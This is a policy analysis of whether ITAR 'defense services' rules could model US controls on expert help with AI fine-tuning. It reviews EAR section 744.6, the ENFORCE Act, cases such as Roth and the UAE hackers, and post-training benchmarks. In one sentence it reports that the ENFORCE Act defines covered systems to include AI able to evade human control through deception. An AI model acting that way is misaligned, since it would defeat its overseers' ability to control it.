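# ITAR "defense services" controls as a model for controlling help with AI fine-tuning

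## What the ITAR controls when it controls a "defense service"

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), parts 120 to 130 of title 22 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), are the US State Department's rules on exporting arms and arms-related help. They apply to weapons, the technical information behind weapons, and "defense services", which are roughly the expert help that Americans give to foreigners. The rules control help because an expert can pass on a capability without passing on a secret. For example, an engineer who has read only published papers may still get a foreign team's guidance system to work. Help with AI models raises a similar problem, since much of the know-how is published and teams often lack someone who can apply it. Few writers on AI policy name the ITAR as their model, though many propose a similar control under another name.

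The AI activity here is mostly fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change its behavior or fit it to a task. A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of data, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning then adjusts those weights with a much smaller amount of chosen material. The model may train on examples of good answers, or it may attempt a task while a scoring rule, called the reward, grades its attempts. In the second case, training shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, a foreign team can fine-tune it on its own machines without receiving any files from an American.

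An outside expert mostly adds judgment. She can choose and clean the data, or design a reward that the model cannot satisfy by a trick. She can set up the training run by picking its settings and dividing the work among many chips, and work out why it has stalled. Later she can test whether the model does the task and help the team deploy it by connecting it to users, tools or equipment. She can do much of this in conversation.

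### Assistance, data and training

eCFR's *Defense service*, from the government's continuously updated online code, gives the definition in force, 22 CFR 120.32. It has three parts, labeled here as assistance, data and training.

The assistance limb covers giving a foreign person help, including training, with a defense article. A defense article is an item on the US Munitions List, the ITAR's list of controlled arms and related technology. The limb lists fifteen kinds of help, including help with design, development, testing, repair, modification and "use". A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident, or protected refugee or asylee, and the term also covers foreign companies and governments. The limb applies whether the foreign person is in the United States or abroad, so it covers helping a foreign graduate student in Tennessee.

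The data limb covers providing technical data to a foreign person. Technical data is information needed to design, make or use a defense article. It excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that universities commonly teach, as well as information in the public domain. The ITAR defines public domain information as published information that is generally accessible to the public, for instance through bookstores, libraries, patents or open conferences.

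The training part of the definition covers military training of foreign units and forces, regular or irregular. It applies even when no defense article is involved, and it includes informal instruction, correspondence courses and military advice.

Of the three, the assistance limb matters most for the comparison with AI, and it covers more than it first appears to. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), an August 2026 rule on civil aircraft fitted with anti-missile equipment, gives the example of brakes for an ordinary aircraft, which are not on the Munitions List. A mechanic who repairs those brakes for a foreign person while they are installed in a listed aircraft still performs a defense service, because she is helping that person maintain the aircraft. Helping to modify an aircraft so that it can take the anti-missile equipment is also a defense service,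 even before anyone installs the equipment.

The same reasoning seems to apply to software. A general-purpose language model is not a munition, but an engineer who fine-tuned one for a foreign army to use in a listed weapon would be helping that army modify or operate the weapon. Fine-tuning the same model for a foreign bank would not be a defense service, because no defense article would be involved.

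The August rule also shows when the State Department thinks control is not worthwhile. The Department removed many of these aircraft and their routine servicing from the Munitions List. It reasoned that such servicing gives no "critical military or intelligence advantage", its general test for what belongs on the List, and that foreign competitors offer the same work without similar regulation.

### Why public information does not exempt the expert

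Suppose a retired American engineer flies abroad to help a foreign manufacturer with a missile seeker. She carries no documents and tells her hosts only what they could read in textbooks. She still needs the State Department's approval before she starts. Part 124 of the ITAR, *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services*, requires approval "whether or not technical data is to be disclosed or used". Section 124.1(a) gives the example of a US person who, like her, relies entirely on information in the public domain.

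The exclusion of public information from technical data doesn't change this, because it limits only the data limb. The engineer could have mailed the textbooks to her hosts without asking anyone. The assistance limb has no equivalent exclusion. It depends on whether she helped a foreign person with a defense article, regardless of where she learned what she knows. The distinction makes some sense, because an engineer can pick out the four pages that matter and notice that the manufacturer has misread them, which is help that the textbooks alone don't provide.

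The distinction also means that the same words can be controlled in one setting but not in another. A professor who lectures on control theory to a class that includes foreign students is teaching general principles. If she then helps one of the foreign students apply the lecture to a particular missile, she is assisting with a defense article.

The usual form of approval for such help is a technical assistance agreement, or a manufacturing license agreement if the foreign party will produce the article. The American party drafts the agreement and submits it to the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), the State Department office that runs the ITAR. The agreement cannot take effect until DDTC approves it in writing. It must describe the defense articles, the assistance and any technical data as precisely as possible, state its duration, name the countries involved, and bar the foreign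 party from passing the service or data to other foreign persons without authorization. Once DDTC approves, the American party can generally provide the services described without a further license. Changes of scope, upgrades and extensions need new approval, but for minor administrative changes, such as a new delivery schedule, the American party need only send DDTC a copy within thirty days.

The approval therefore applies to a described project between named parties. That suits a contract to overhaul a radar. It would suit fine-tuning less well if the team did not know at the outset which data or methods it would need, although a broadly worded agreement might cover this.

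One exemption bears quite directly on AI. The Code of Federal Regulations lets Americans maintain unclassified American equipment owned by NATO governments, Australia, Japan or Sweden, and train others to maintain it, without an agreement, subject to several conditions and excluded items. The work is limited to inspection, testing, calibration and repair. It may make the equipment more reliable, but it may not include any modification that enhances performance or capability. Fine-tuning usually aims to enhance one or the other, so under the same rule most of it would need approval, even for close allies.

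The penalties come from the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR. A person who willfully breaks the rules faces up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The State Department can also impose civil penalties of more than $1.2 million per violation without proving willfulness, and can bar an offender from ITAR-controlled trade.

### A professor and three hackers

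*United States v. Roth* is the case that American universities know best. J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked with a local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, on an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators for drones. These devices use ionized gas to control airflow over a wing. Roth brought two graduate students into the research, one Chinese and one Iranian, and in 2006 he took project material with him on a trip to China. The university's export control officer had warned him that the project was controlled. A jury convicted him in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and exporting defense articles and services without a license, and the trial judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit affirmed in 2011.

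In *Roth*, the data were the reports and test results that Roth shared with the students or carried abroad. The service was his work with the students on the actuators, which amounted to helping foreign persons develop and test military technology on a campus in the United States. The two overlapped in practice, as they would in any laboratory. The appeal mainly concerned whether the project's data and hardware were defense articles, and what Roth had to know to be convicted. The court held that the government must prove a defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, but need not prove he knew the item was on the Munitions List.

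*Roth* is weaker support for controlling expertise alone than its reputation suggests. The information came from a restricted military contract and was not public, so the court did not have to decide whether supervising the students would have been a crime if they had used only published material.

In a closer case, the Justice Department announced an agreement in September 2021 with Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, three former members of the US intelligence community or military. They had worked for an American company that supplied cyber services to the United Arab Emirates under technical assistance agreements that forbade, among other things, targeting Americans. Around the start of 2016 the three moved to an Emirati company that did similar work for the same government. Their old employer had told its staff that this work was a defense service and that Americans needed a separate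 agreement to do it for the Emirati company, but the three went ahead without one.

The Justice Department's ITAR allegations mostly concerned services. The three managers supported, directed and supervised the building of two "zero-click" systems, which could break into a phone without its owner touching anything. Prosecutors also alleged that after leaving the American company, the men sought its ITAR-controlled information from former colleagues. The core of the charge did not depend on this allegation, because supervising a team is assistance even if the supervisor hands over no documents. The assistance part of the definition does require a defense article, most plausibly the hacking systems themselves.

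The three agreed to pay a combined $1,685,000 and accept limits on their future work, including a lifetime ban on US security clearances, and prosecutors deferred the charges. The case has limited legal authority because no court tested the Justice Department's reading of "defense service". The charges also included computer fraud, so it is unclear how much of the penalty was for the unlicensed service. But the case shows that the government will treat managing skilled technical work as an export.

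### Attempts to redraw the definition

The State Department has been trying to rewrite this definition for fifteen years. Stagg (2025), in *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes*, counts proposals in 2011, 2013 and 2015 before the most recent one in 2024. (The early proposals, like *Roth*, refer to the definition as § 120.9, its number before DDTC's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) gathered the ITAR's definitions into a single subpart.)

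The 2011 proposal would have limited the assistance limb to help that uses something other than public-domain data, which would have removed the feature that makes the rule interesting for AI. The retired engineer with her textbooks would have needed no approval under that limb, and neither would an AI specialist who helped with a weapon, as long as the specialist worked only from published methods.

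The 2015 version made the control depend on what the helper already knew, rather than on the information used in helping. It covered assistance by anyone who knew US-origin technical data directly related to the article. A former insider would have needed approval even if she used only published sources, while an outsider who had never seen such data would not. This was a shrewd compromise, because it is easier to prove where an expert used to work than which of her memories she drew on. Neither version became law, but the State Department twice proposed narrowing the assistance limb, which suggests that officials thought it was broader than necessary.

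In July 2024 the State Department took the opposite approach. Its proposed assistance provision had no public-domain condition, and it left § 124.1 unchanged, so help based wholly on public information would still need approval. The proposal changed "Assistance (including training)" to "assistance, including training or consulting". The department described this as a clarification, saying that it had never taken training to mean only direct instruction, and that giving a foreign person the means to run its own training course, or helping to develop one, already counted. The proposal also added "disabling" and "degradation" to the list of activities, to make explicit that the rule covers cyber services that damage a defense article without destroying it.

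In the larger change, the State Department proposed a new Munitions List entry for assistance that "creates, supports, or improves intelligence activities", even if no defense article was involved. The recipient would have to be a foreign government, unit or force, or its proxy or agent, and the helper would have to receive compensation, such as money, a gift or a political favor. The department added the compensation test to avoid covering volunteers, such as hobbyists who comment on public satellite images of the war in Ukraine, and asked for suggestions of a better test. A parallel entry would have replaced the training provision with a fuller description of military assistance. The same day, the Commerce Department published a companion proposal to extend its own controls on what Americans may do for foreign military, security and intelligence services.

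Both new entries use a drafting method known as "catch and release". The text first catches a broad class of activity, then releases specified parts of it. For intelligence assistance the releases include:

- medical, translation, financial, legal and administrative services;
- training and advice made up entirely of general principles that schools and universities commonly teach;
- information technology services that support ordinary business and are not specific to one sector;
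- maintenance or repair of a commodity or software.

Nobody drafted this with fine-tuning in mind, but it could apply to it. An American paid to fine-tune a model so that it sorts intercepted messages for a foreign spy agency would be improving intelligence activities. She could hardly call the work an ordinary business service, and a lecture on how training works would be released only if she kept to general principles. A translation model for the same agency is harder to classify, because the list of releases includes translation services but not building translation software. The release for commonly taught principles applies to the new intelligence and military entries but not to the assistance limb, so help with a defense article would remain controlled however elementary its content.

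The State Department expected few license applications and minimal costs, reasoning that most people who do such work already need approval for something else. But according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Regulatory Agenda Previews USML Updates, ITAR Changes* (2025), defense companies and trade groups told DDTC that the proposal was unclear and too broad, and would lengthen already long licensing times. DDTC had hoped to finish the rule by September 2025, then set a December deadline.

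That deadline passed without a new definition. On June 8, 2026, the eCFR still had the old three-part definition, and the brake example in the August rule is based on the same idea of help with a listed article. The State Department now appears to be addressing the question as part of a larger revision. *Imports Exports Among Topics of Upcoming Trade Related Rules*, a summary of the federal agenda of July 2026, lists a planned proposal to revise the definition of technical data and give defense services their own paragraphs on the Munitions List. PolicyRisk's *State Dept Seeks Comments on Secret Defense Export Form* reports a review of the List "and Related Definitions", with comments due by November 30, 2026.

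The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) reports that the department expects to start issuing general licenses in January 2027. These licenses would approve in advance the transfer of less sensitive, routinely traded items to trusted allies such as South Korea. Fewer transactions would then need individual permission, but the definition of a defense service would not change.

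## Existing and proposed US controls on help with AI

The ITAR already covers some work on AI, such as helping a foreign person tune or debug a model that guides a missile or ranks targets for a listed weapon. Friling Law's guide for defense companies, *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, warns that advice in a video call or at a whiteboard may count. According to the guide, the State Department often asks whether the AI has a uniquely military purpose, whether its developer optimized it for the battlefield, and how deeply it is integrated into the weapon's systems. The guide cites no case in which the department penalized anyone for tuning a model, so these claims are a lawyer's interpretation of a rule written with hardware in mind.

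Most commercial fine-tuning falls outside the ITAR, but software that analyzes satellite images or predicts when machines will need repair is harder to classify. Friling Law thinks the Commerce Department's rules may cover such software, at least until someone adapts it for a weapon.

### What Americans may not "support"

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most of the EAR controls items, but section 744.6 forbids a "U.S. person" to "support" certain weapons and intelligence work without a license, even if no American product is involved. BIS first restricted Americans' activities in this way in 1991, to keep them out of foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programs.

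Under the Commerce Department's rules, "U.S. person" covers citizens, permanent residents, and protected refugees and asylees, wherever they are. It also covers companies organized under US law, their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is therefore a U.S. person whose help the department can control, but he is a foreign person under the ITAR.

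eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, which gives the text in force on August 13, 2026, lists the work that Americans may not support:

- nuclear explosive devices, except in certain exempt countries;
- missiles, in countries that raise missile-proliferation concerns or are under a unilateral US embargo;
- chemical or biological weapons, anywhere;
- whole plants for making the precursors of chemical weapons, outside the Australia Group of cooperating countries;
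- military intelligence, in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and countries that the United States embargoes or designates as supporters of terrorism.

"Support" includes shipping foreign goods between foreign countries, but the important part for AI is "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit one of these end uses. Cleaning data for a model, designing its reward or taking a job on the team could all qualify. Support is broader than assistance under the ITAR in that it doesn't depend on a listed article or a particular kind of help, but narrower in that few end uses count and the helper must have "knowledge" of them.

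Weinstein and Wolf (2023), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explain that knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability that the work will serve a forbidden use, and that deliberately avoiding the facts doesn't protect a person. A consultant therefore can't avoid the controls by asking her client not to tell her what the model is for. But if a foreign university hires her to fine-tune a chemistry model and nothing suggests it will be used for a weapon, she doesn't need a license merely because such a model could help someone build one.

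BIS can require a license even when a person does not know that their activity would support a listed end use. It does this by informing the person, or the public through the Federal Register, that the activity "could involve" such support. The notice may be oral if a written one follows within two working days. BIS used this power in October 2022 to restrict Americans' help with advanced chip production in China. The connection to weapons was indirect, since it depended on the computers that might one day contain the chips. BIS could presumably make a similar argument about help with training large models.

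The chip notice, however, would be a poor template for controlling help with fine-tuning. It currently applies to people who authorize, deliver or service particular items, and it exempts most individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or close partner countries. An expert who fine-tunes a model in conversation with a foreign team may have nothing to deliver or service. BIS would have to write a broader notice to cover her.

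A license is also hard to get. BIS denies applications for the weapons-related uses if the support would make a material contribution, and it applies a presumption of denial to military intelligence uses. Section 744.6 therefore operates more like a ban than the ITAR does, since the ITAR's technical assistance agreements allow a great deal of approved work.

### Ordinary militaries and published models

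Suppose an American helps a personnel office in the Chinese army fine-tune a model to draft its reports. Section 744.6 seems not to apply, because the office isn't part of military intelligence. The ITAR may not apply either, because the reports are not defense articles and the work is not obviously military training or advice.

In December 2022, Congress gave BIS the power to close this gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR. The Act had covered Americans' activities relating only to foreign military intelligence services, and the amendment extended it to foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". In July 2024, BIS proposed using part of this power in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). Americans would need a license to support military users from Macau and the countries under a US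 arms embargo, which include China, or to help produce military items for them. They would also need one to support civilian or military intelligence agencies in 45 countries, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

The State Department's companion proposal on defense services would release ordinary business IT services from its controls. BIS would require a license for those services if the customer was an intelligence agency in one of the 45 countries. An American who fine-tuned an office assistant for Egyptian intelligence might therefore need a license from BIS but no approval from the State Department. If the ITAR did apply, State Department approval would be enough. BIS expected the rule to generate only 150 additional submissions.

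The proposal also exposed a disagreement about whether section 744.6 covers help based only on public information, which matters because so many AI methods and models are public. Weinstein and Wolf maintain that the section applies even when all the underlying technology is open source or published, much as the ITAR does for help with a weapon. BIS described its "longstanding policy" as the opposite, and proposed adding an exclusion for activities relating to published items to the definition of support. The text now in force better supports Weinstein and Wolf's reading, because its exclusion for published information applies only to the chip notice and not to the main list of weapons and intelligence uses. Still, BIS would find it awkward to prosecute someone for conduct that it had publicly described as outside the rule.

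The exclusion could matter a great deal for open-weight models. If their weights count as published, an American who fine-tuned such a model for a Chinese army unit could argue that her work did not count as support because it related to a published item. BIS could reply that the fine-tuned weights were a new, unpublished item, and the proposal doesn't settle which reading is correct.

The proposal had not become law by August 13, 2026, when section 744.6 still covered only military intelligence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists it on the Commerce Department's agenda in 2025. BIS has since used 744.24, the section number it had reserved for intelligence agencies, for a rule about data centers, so it would at least have to renumber the proposal before adopting it.

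### The May 2025 statement on AI training

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on May 13, 2025, lists three activities that may require a license under existing rules. Two involve supplying advanced chips to cloud providers and similar companies. The third is a U.S. person providing support, or performing any contract, service or employment, with knowledge that the work may assist the training of AI models for parties headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

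BIS introduced the whole list with a condition. The activities may require a license when there is knowledge that the model "will be used" for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A law-firm summary, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, reads the statement the same way. A consultant who helps a Chinese shopping site train a model to recommend shoes would fit that description of the activity, but she would need a license only if she knew both that her work might assist the training and that the model was meant for one of these uses.

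The statement therefore creates little new law, although it may change behavior. BIS told companies to look for warning signs that a customer is training models for Chinese parties. It also warned that it may add foreign companies to the Entity List, its list of organizations subject to special license requirements, for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if the companies have broken no rule. A cautious American consultant might turn down work she could lawfully accept.

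It is not entirely clear whether "training" in the statement includes fine-tuning. BIS defined it as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model while using optimization algorithms to evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. Fine-tuning works this way, and nothing in the definition requires the developer to start from scratch. A reinforcement learning run, in which a model makes many thousands of graded attempts at a task, fits the definition. A job that uses three hundred example answers fits less well, because that is hardly a large quantity of data, and connecting a finished model to a database is not training.

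Section 744.6 makes the definition of "training" less important because it already covers any service that a U.S. person knows may benefit Chinese military intelligence. That person would need a license to fine-tune or install a model for a Chinese military intelligence agency, whether or not the work counted as "training".

### Proposals to license or forbid the help

Weinstein and Wolf's article is one of the few policy proposals on AI to mention defense services by name. They list the ITAR alongside the EAR as an existing tool, but don't propose an ITAR-style rule for AI in general. They note that an American who uses AI to help a foreign person develop a better weapon already needs approval, even if the AI itself is uncontrolled. They mainly suggest using section 744.6 and the power Congress added in 2022, especially if officials can't write clear technical thresholds for dangerous models.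 A control on conduct doesn't need such thresholds because it depends on what the American is helping someone do. They concede that such a control would miss work with no known link to a forbidden use, and work by foreigners abroad with foreign technology.

In 2024, a group of House members tried to control help with AI models regardless of the customer's purpose. The *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act* would have let the president require a license for exporting "covered artificial intelligence systems" and for "other activities" that may support them. Its sponsors described this as a "U.S. persons" control and did not invoke the ITAR, but like the ITAR, the bill would have defined a class of dangerous items and controlled services connected with them.

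The bill's list of activities overlaps heavily with the ITAR definition of a defense service. Both include design, development, production, use, operation, maintenance and repair. The bill left out testing and modification, the ITAR terms closest to evaluating and fine-tuning a model. The omission probably would have made no difference, because the bill added a catch-all for "the performance of services relating to" covered systems. The bill went further than the ITAR by covering activities that only "may support" the listed work and by not requiring a foreign recipient. Read literally, it would have let the government require a license for an American's work for an American lab, though nothing suggests that its sponsors wanted this.

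The Commerce Department would have had a year to write a final definition of "covered" systems. Until it did, the term would have included any system that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, such as helping people make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. It would also have included systems that someone "could foreseeably" modify to have such abilities. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* objected that language this broad could cover applications with no relevance to national security. Fine-tuning strengthens the objection, since a harmless model could be covered because of what someone might later fine-tune it to do.

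The House Foreign Affairs Committee warned in its summary of the bill that American researchers could work in Chinese labs on AI capable of advancing bioweapons, "with no way for BIS to respond". This was somewhat overstated, because BIS could already act if a researcher knew that her work would support a bioweapon, or could notify her that it might. But BIS would have had difficulty restricting the work of a researcher who improved a general-purpose model with no weapons program in mind. The committee approved the bill 43 to 3, according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*, but Congress never enacted it. The entry *ENFORCE Act* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct.

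Later bills have moved away from requiring licenses for services. Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would use criminal law to stop Americans from advancing AI in China. According to PolicySoup's summary, the bill would outlaw most research and development involving "Chinese entities of concern" and is still in committee. Such a ban would presumably cover helping those entities fine-tune a model, even one that only answered customer complaints. In the House, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) covers semiconductor exports but not expert help.

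*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) makes the recent proposal closest to controlling help with fine-tuning, which is to stop American data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor from selling to Chinese AI labs. These companies hire professionals to write example answers. They also build simulated workplaces in which an AI agent attempts tasks while software grades the results. When a lab finds something its model can't do, it often orders new material from them. Dagher cites reporting that the top six Chinese labs spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies. An expert who advised those labs on data and rewards would be providing much the same help on a smaller scale.

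Dagher relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) rather than the ITAR or the EAR. IEEPA lets the president restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Justice Department already uses it to run the Data Security Program, which restricts sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China and other countries. That program excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, which is much of what AI labs buy. Dagher's plan would therefore need a new executive order and a new rule covering "AI development services". The rule would bar direct sales to listed Chinese developers. For any other customer, the seller would have to establish who owned it and what the data would train.

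Dagher's proposed rule would not require a link to weapons, so it would apply to ordinary commercial training, which BIS's 2025 statement does not cover. It would control data made to a customer's specification but exempt datasets open to the public. The ITAR similarly distinguishes publishing from helping, though Dagher doesn't make that comparison. His categories concern data and training environments, so the rule might not cover a consultant who supplied only advice.

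### Controls on the model itself

The US government has so far controlled access to models and chips more forcefully than help with AI. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 US officials ordered the AI company Anthropic to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Anthropic suspended both and restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

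The order is in tension with BIS's older position on remote access. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS had long held that no export occurred when a foreigner used software on an American server without downloading it. An order of this kind also doesn't restrict expert help with other models. While the suspension lasted, an American could still fly to Shanghai and help a company fine-tune an open-weight model, even though an Anthropic customer in Paris could lose access to Fable 5.

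BIS extended its controls on computing power in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule may hamper Chinese labs that train large models on rented machines, but many fine-tuning jobs need far fewer chips, and it doesn't cover advice.

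The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That system also included Export Control Classification Number 4E091, which Kirkland & Ellis (2025) describe as covering the weights of closed-source models. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out after a 2026 decision by the Government Accountability Office. BIS has now removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

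The Commerce Department's control list therefore no longer has a specific entry for AI model weights. Weights can still be subject to the ITAR if they belong to a weapon, and the EAR still forbids sending unlisted software to a foreign weapons program. But a general-purpose model, unlike a missile, is not a listed item, and most of the help that the ITAR controls is help with listed items. To control help with fine-tuning in the same way, the government would first have to list some models, as the ENFORCE Act proposed. Otherwise it would have to define the control by the customer or the purpose, as section 744.6 does.

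## Which help would count, and whether control would work

An argument for controlling help with AI as the ITAR controls help with weapons needs four premises:

1. Skilled help gives a foreign team abilities that it could not get from downloaded weights and published papers.
2. A rule can separate harmful help from the rest.
3. If Americans stopped helping, the team would have to do without.
4. The gain in security would outweigh the cost.

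Dagher assumes something close to all four premises in his proposal on custom training data, though he doesn't invoke the ITAR. They may hold for one kind of help but not for another.

### What an expert adds

In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) described how engineers at the American chip company Nvidia had helped DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. Citing Nvidia's records, the committee's chairman wrote that this help produced "major training efficiency gains". DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time, less than American developers typically need for a model of that class. Nvidia had made the H800 as a slower chip for the Chinese market (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls: Safeguard or a Straitjacket?*), so its engineers' help may have partly undone the controls on hardware. Nvidia had a commercial reason to help. Bloomberg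 Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia proposed offering DeepSeek's model to businesses as a product that would run on Nvidia hardware.

The letter is good evidence that expert help has value, but how much is hard to say, because Nvidia described the work as "co-design" and DeepSeek's own engineers presumably did part of it. The letter also concerns training a model from scratch, a much larger job than most fine-tuning.

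No published trial seems to compare teams fine-tuning a model with and without a human expert's help. The nearest substitutes are experiments on AI agents, models that can run programs and work through a long task alone. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small untuned model, a test to improve its score on, one H100 chip and ten hours. The best agent raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. Versions of these small models tuned by their developers' own teams scored 51.1 percent.

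In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) then gave agents some of what an experienced engineer knows, written out as workflows and rules. For example, the rules required agents to do a short trial run before a long one and to check their data against the format of the test. The score of an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 23.21 to 26.94, and the score of one using DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.13 to 19.58. This expertise helped both agents, especially the weaker one, but anyone can download it.

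By November the best agent in *TrainExplorer* (2026), using the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, had reached a score of 39.02, compared with 31.70 for the same model in an ordinary coding tool. The *TrainExplorer* system had a library of more than 300 papers on training, from which one agent chose methods that suited the task. It then changed one thing at a time to isolate the effect of each change. The retired missile engineer was more useful than her textbooks mainly because she could choose the right pages from public literature, and software can now do some of that.

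The developers' teams used far more computing power and tuned their models for general use, so the remaining gap of 12 points does not measure the value of human experts. Agents sometimes beat those teams at tuning a model for one narrow task, which is what many customers want. Working on Google's Gemma-3-4B, one agent in Rank and colleagues' study reached 89 percent on a test of issuing commands to other software, against 67 percent for Google's own tuned version. But these were all small models tuned on a single chip, so the results are weak evidence about tuning a very large model across thousands of chips.

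The best evidence that know-how is still scarce comes from the market for training data. Dagher describes simulated firms that the data company Mercor built to test and train agents. Building them took 256 professionals, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, five to ten days each. He also cites interviews by the research group Epoch AI with 18 people in the industry, who found experts fairly easy to hire but hard to manage and check. A model that practices on a badly built task learns the wrong thing. The know-how for building good tasks and managing the experts who make them isn't in a paper that a lab could download.

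Unwritten know-how may not stay out of reach, however. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that companies are writing down their institutional knowledge so that AI agents can use it, which also makes it easier to steal. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a language model that drew unwritten know-how out of expert tutors' conversations and passed it on to novices. A lab could try the same with its engineers' chat logs, though tutoring differs from AI training.

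### Three ways to define harmful help

A missile seeker has few uses besides guiding missiles, but the same model weights can be tuned to draft a hospital's letters or sort an army's intercepts. A rule for AI could depend on the model, the known use or the customer.

With a list of models, which the ENFORCE Act would have created, Americans could know in advance which projects need permission. But an engineer would need permission to tune a listed model for a French hospital, though not to tune a small unlisted model to find tanks in drone footage. Leaving the second project uncontrolled could be a serious error. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that models built for one military purpose do that job better than general ones, and that rules based on computing power don't apply to them.

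The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) defends the bill as narrower than it looks, because it imposed no restrictions by itself, covered only systems with dangerous capabilities, and let officials fit controls to specific threats. This defense supports controlling weights more than controlling help, because the foundation describes the bill as merely confirming BIS's authority over model weights and doesn't discuss the services the bill also covered.

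A rule based on known use, like section 744.6, doesn't restrict help to the hospital. But it tends to miss help whose purpose the customer hides or hasn't chosen yet, since a lab may tune a general model and supply it to an army months later. Weinstein and Wolf point out that official guidance expects exporters to resolve any "red flags" before going ahead. However, a lab that wants a better general-purpose model has no reason to mention an army, so there may be no red flag to resolve.

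A rule that names customers avoids the need to prove a purpose. It would cover ordinary commercial help to a Chinese lab without affecting the hospital, but it would also forbid harmless work for a listed company, and it would miss affiliates and intermediaries until officials listed them too, which can take time. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department stalled for months over listing Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, before adding it in November 2026. Dagher replies that data companies have only a handful of well-known customers and can find out who owns each one. This seems right for a vendor with large contracts, but less so for a freelance consultant who gets an email from a new company in Singapore.

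### Six cases

The table applies the ITAR, section 744.6 of the EAR and the ENFORCE Act to six kinds of help. Its last column assumes that Congress has enacted the ENFORCE Act and the president has used the power to require licenses. "Post-training" means the tuning that follows a model's initial training. The entries are interpretations, since no court seems to have decided a similar case.

| Help from an American person or company | ITAR | EAR section 744.6 | ENFORCE Act |
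|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning an open-weight model for a foreign air force's targeting | Yes, if the model works with a listed weapon or targeting system | Only for a listed use, such as military intelligence in certain countries | Yes, if the model is a covered system |
| Advising a Chinese commercial lab on post-training | No, unless the work involves a defense article | Only with knowledge of a listed use, or after a BIS notice | Yes, if the lab's model is covered |
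| Selling that lab custom training data | No, unless the data are technical data or the work involves a defense article | Same as for advice | Probably, as a service relating to a covered system |
| Teaching a university course with foreign students | No, if it keeps to general principles | No, unless the teacher knows it may assist a listed use | Unclear, if students work on a covered system |
| Answering a stranger's question on a public code forum | Unlikely, unless the code is for a defense article | No, without knowledge of a listed use | Possible, if the code is for a covered system |
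| Hosting a model that writes a foreign customer's fine-tuning code | Unclear, even if the code is for a defense article | Possible, if the provider knows of a listed use | Possible, if either model is covered |

The ITAR handles the air force case best, because its test doesn't depend on whether the weights are public or whether the country is friendly. Khlaaf and colleagues report that commercial labs are working with militaries to fine-tune general models on military data, and they think the Munitions List may already cover some data of this kind. If so, an American might need approval to hand over the data as well as to do the tuning.

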